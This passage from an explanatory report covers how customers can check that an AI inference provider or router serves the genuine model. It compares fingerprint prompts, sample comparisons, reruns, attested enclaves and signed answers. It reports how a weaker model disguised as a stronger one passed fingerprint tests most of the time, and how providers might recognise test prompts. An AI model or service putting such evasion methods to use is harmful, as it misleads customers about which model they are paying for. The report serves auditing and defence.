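|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 12% | 95% | 23% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4% | 76% | 40% |
| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | 6% | 80% | 60% |

The fake passed LLMmap slightly more often than the real Gemma 7B, which passed only 92% of the time. The MMD test was harder to fool because it used a much wider range of prompts. Fakes that imitated a model from another family passed LLMmap at most 6% of the time, but they passed a third test, which judges writing style, more than 95% of the time.

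The weaker model can pass the test by imitating the stronger one on the test's prompts, without becoming more capable. The disguised Gemma 2B solved 9% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the real Gemma 7B solved 50%. Hard questions from a customer's own work could therefore be a better test, because a provider can't easily predict them and a weak model can't easily answer them. The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well a provider could use this method to imitate GPT-6 Astra.

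### Rerunning the model

Someone who holds the weights can check a particular answer by running the model again, but requiring identical text is too strict. Cai and colleagues set two open models to always choose the most likely token, and across 100 prompts the commercial services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the tokens with those of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed, and allows for small numerical differences.

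The rank-based uniformity test is a related method that needs no seed. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks them by the probability the trusted copy assigns to each. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land at any rank. This test also depends on averages, and it is poor at detecting when a service substitutes only some answers. In Zhang, Zhang and Qin's comparison, with 20% of answers substituted and 32 queries, it scored 0.63 and IRIS scored 0.995, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

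Checking individual answers works much better against mixtures, because the checker can choose which ones to check after the provider has replied. If 10% of answers come from a substitute and someone checks 50 at random, the chance that all 50 are genuine is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Recognising test prompts doesn't help the provider, because the answer to any real request might be checked. This assumes the check can reliably identify a substitute from one answer.

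To check an answer from Claude or GPT, a customer would have to send the developer the prompt, the answer, the seed and any other settings that affected the answer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues have called for developers to offer simple verification services. Anthropic could also check Bedrock without customers' help by buying answers there under an ordinary account and rerunning them on its own copy of the model.

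### Attested hardware and signed records

A host can offer stronger evidence by running the model in an enclave whose attestation covers the weights as well as the software. The developer would have to publish a fingerprint of the genuine weights for customers to compare with the attestation. The customer's encrypted connection also has to end inside the enclave, because otherwise the host could send some requests to a cheaper model outside it. The hardware attacks that let a host forge an attestation would also defeat this check.

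An enclave around the router alone, as in AEGIS by Xie and colleagues, doesn't check that the provider is running the right model.

Developers could also sign their answers. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the developer's server computes short fingerprints of the request and the full answer, and signs them together. The customer's software checks that the signature is the developer's and that both fingerprints match what it sent and received. If a trusted router changes something, it adds its own signed receipt for the change. Customers can require a signature, in which case a service that can't provide one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

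This works well against a router that mixes in substitute answers, because those would lack a valid signature. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower scheme that signs only the request and the tool calls, so a router could still alter the text or the model's name. Even Guan's scheme doesn't prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt. On Bedrock, where AWS runs the model, AWS would presumably sign the answers, and its signature would be equally valid on an answer from the wrong model.

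*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes a way to check the router's choices. The customer specifies which providers and models the router may use, when it may switch between them and what it may charge. For example, the router might have to try provider A first and use provider B only if A times out. A program in an enclave enforces these rules and signs a record of every attempt, the token count, the charge and the answer. If the router went straight to B to save money, the customer's software would reject the result.

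The software added less than half a millisecond to nearly all requests in a controlled test, and a prototype on AWS completed 30 live requests, none of which involved switching providers. The record shows where the request went, but the provider that received it could still run a quantised model and report that it ran the full one. *VeriRouter* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs instead of an enclave to show that a router followed its stated rules for choosing a model.

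### Which checks can a customer run?

A customer who can reach the developer's own API can compare samples or use fingerprint prompts without anyone's permission. Many relay customers can't reach it because of regional bans, which is why they use relays. They would have to rely on reference answers that someone else had collected.

Customers can also remove much of a router's motive to substitute a cheaper model by having it use their own API key. The developer then bills the customer directly, so the router saves nothing by switching models. Any requests the router sent elsewhere should also be missing from the developer's usage records. This doesn't help if the host itself runs the wrong model.

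| Method | Can a customer use it alone? | What happens if a provider mixes real and substituted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples | Yes, with a trusted service to compare | Small shares escape unless the customer collects far more answers |
| Token probabilities | Only with the weights, or if both services report them | Substituted answers may stand out, but the provider can withhold the figures or recognise tests |
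| Fingerprint prompts | Yes, with reference answers | Works if the substitute gives itself away often; fails for close relatives, imitators and providers that recognise the prompts |
| Rerunning the model | Only for open models; otherwise the developer must help | Random checks of past answers soon find a substitute |
| Attested hardware | No, the host must provide it, and the developer must identify the weights of a closed model | Prevents mixing if every request ends inside the enclave and the hardware holds |
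| Signed answers | No, whoever runs the model must sign | Exposes a router's substitutes, but not those of a dishonest signer |
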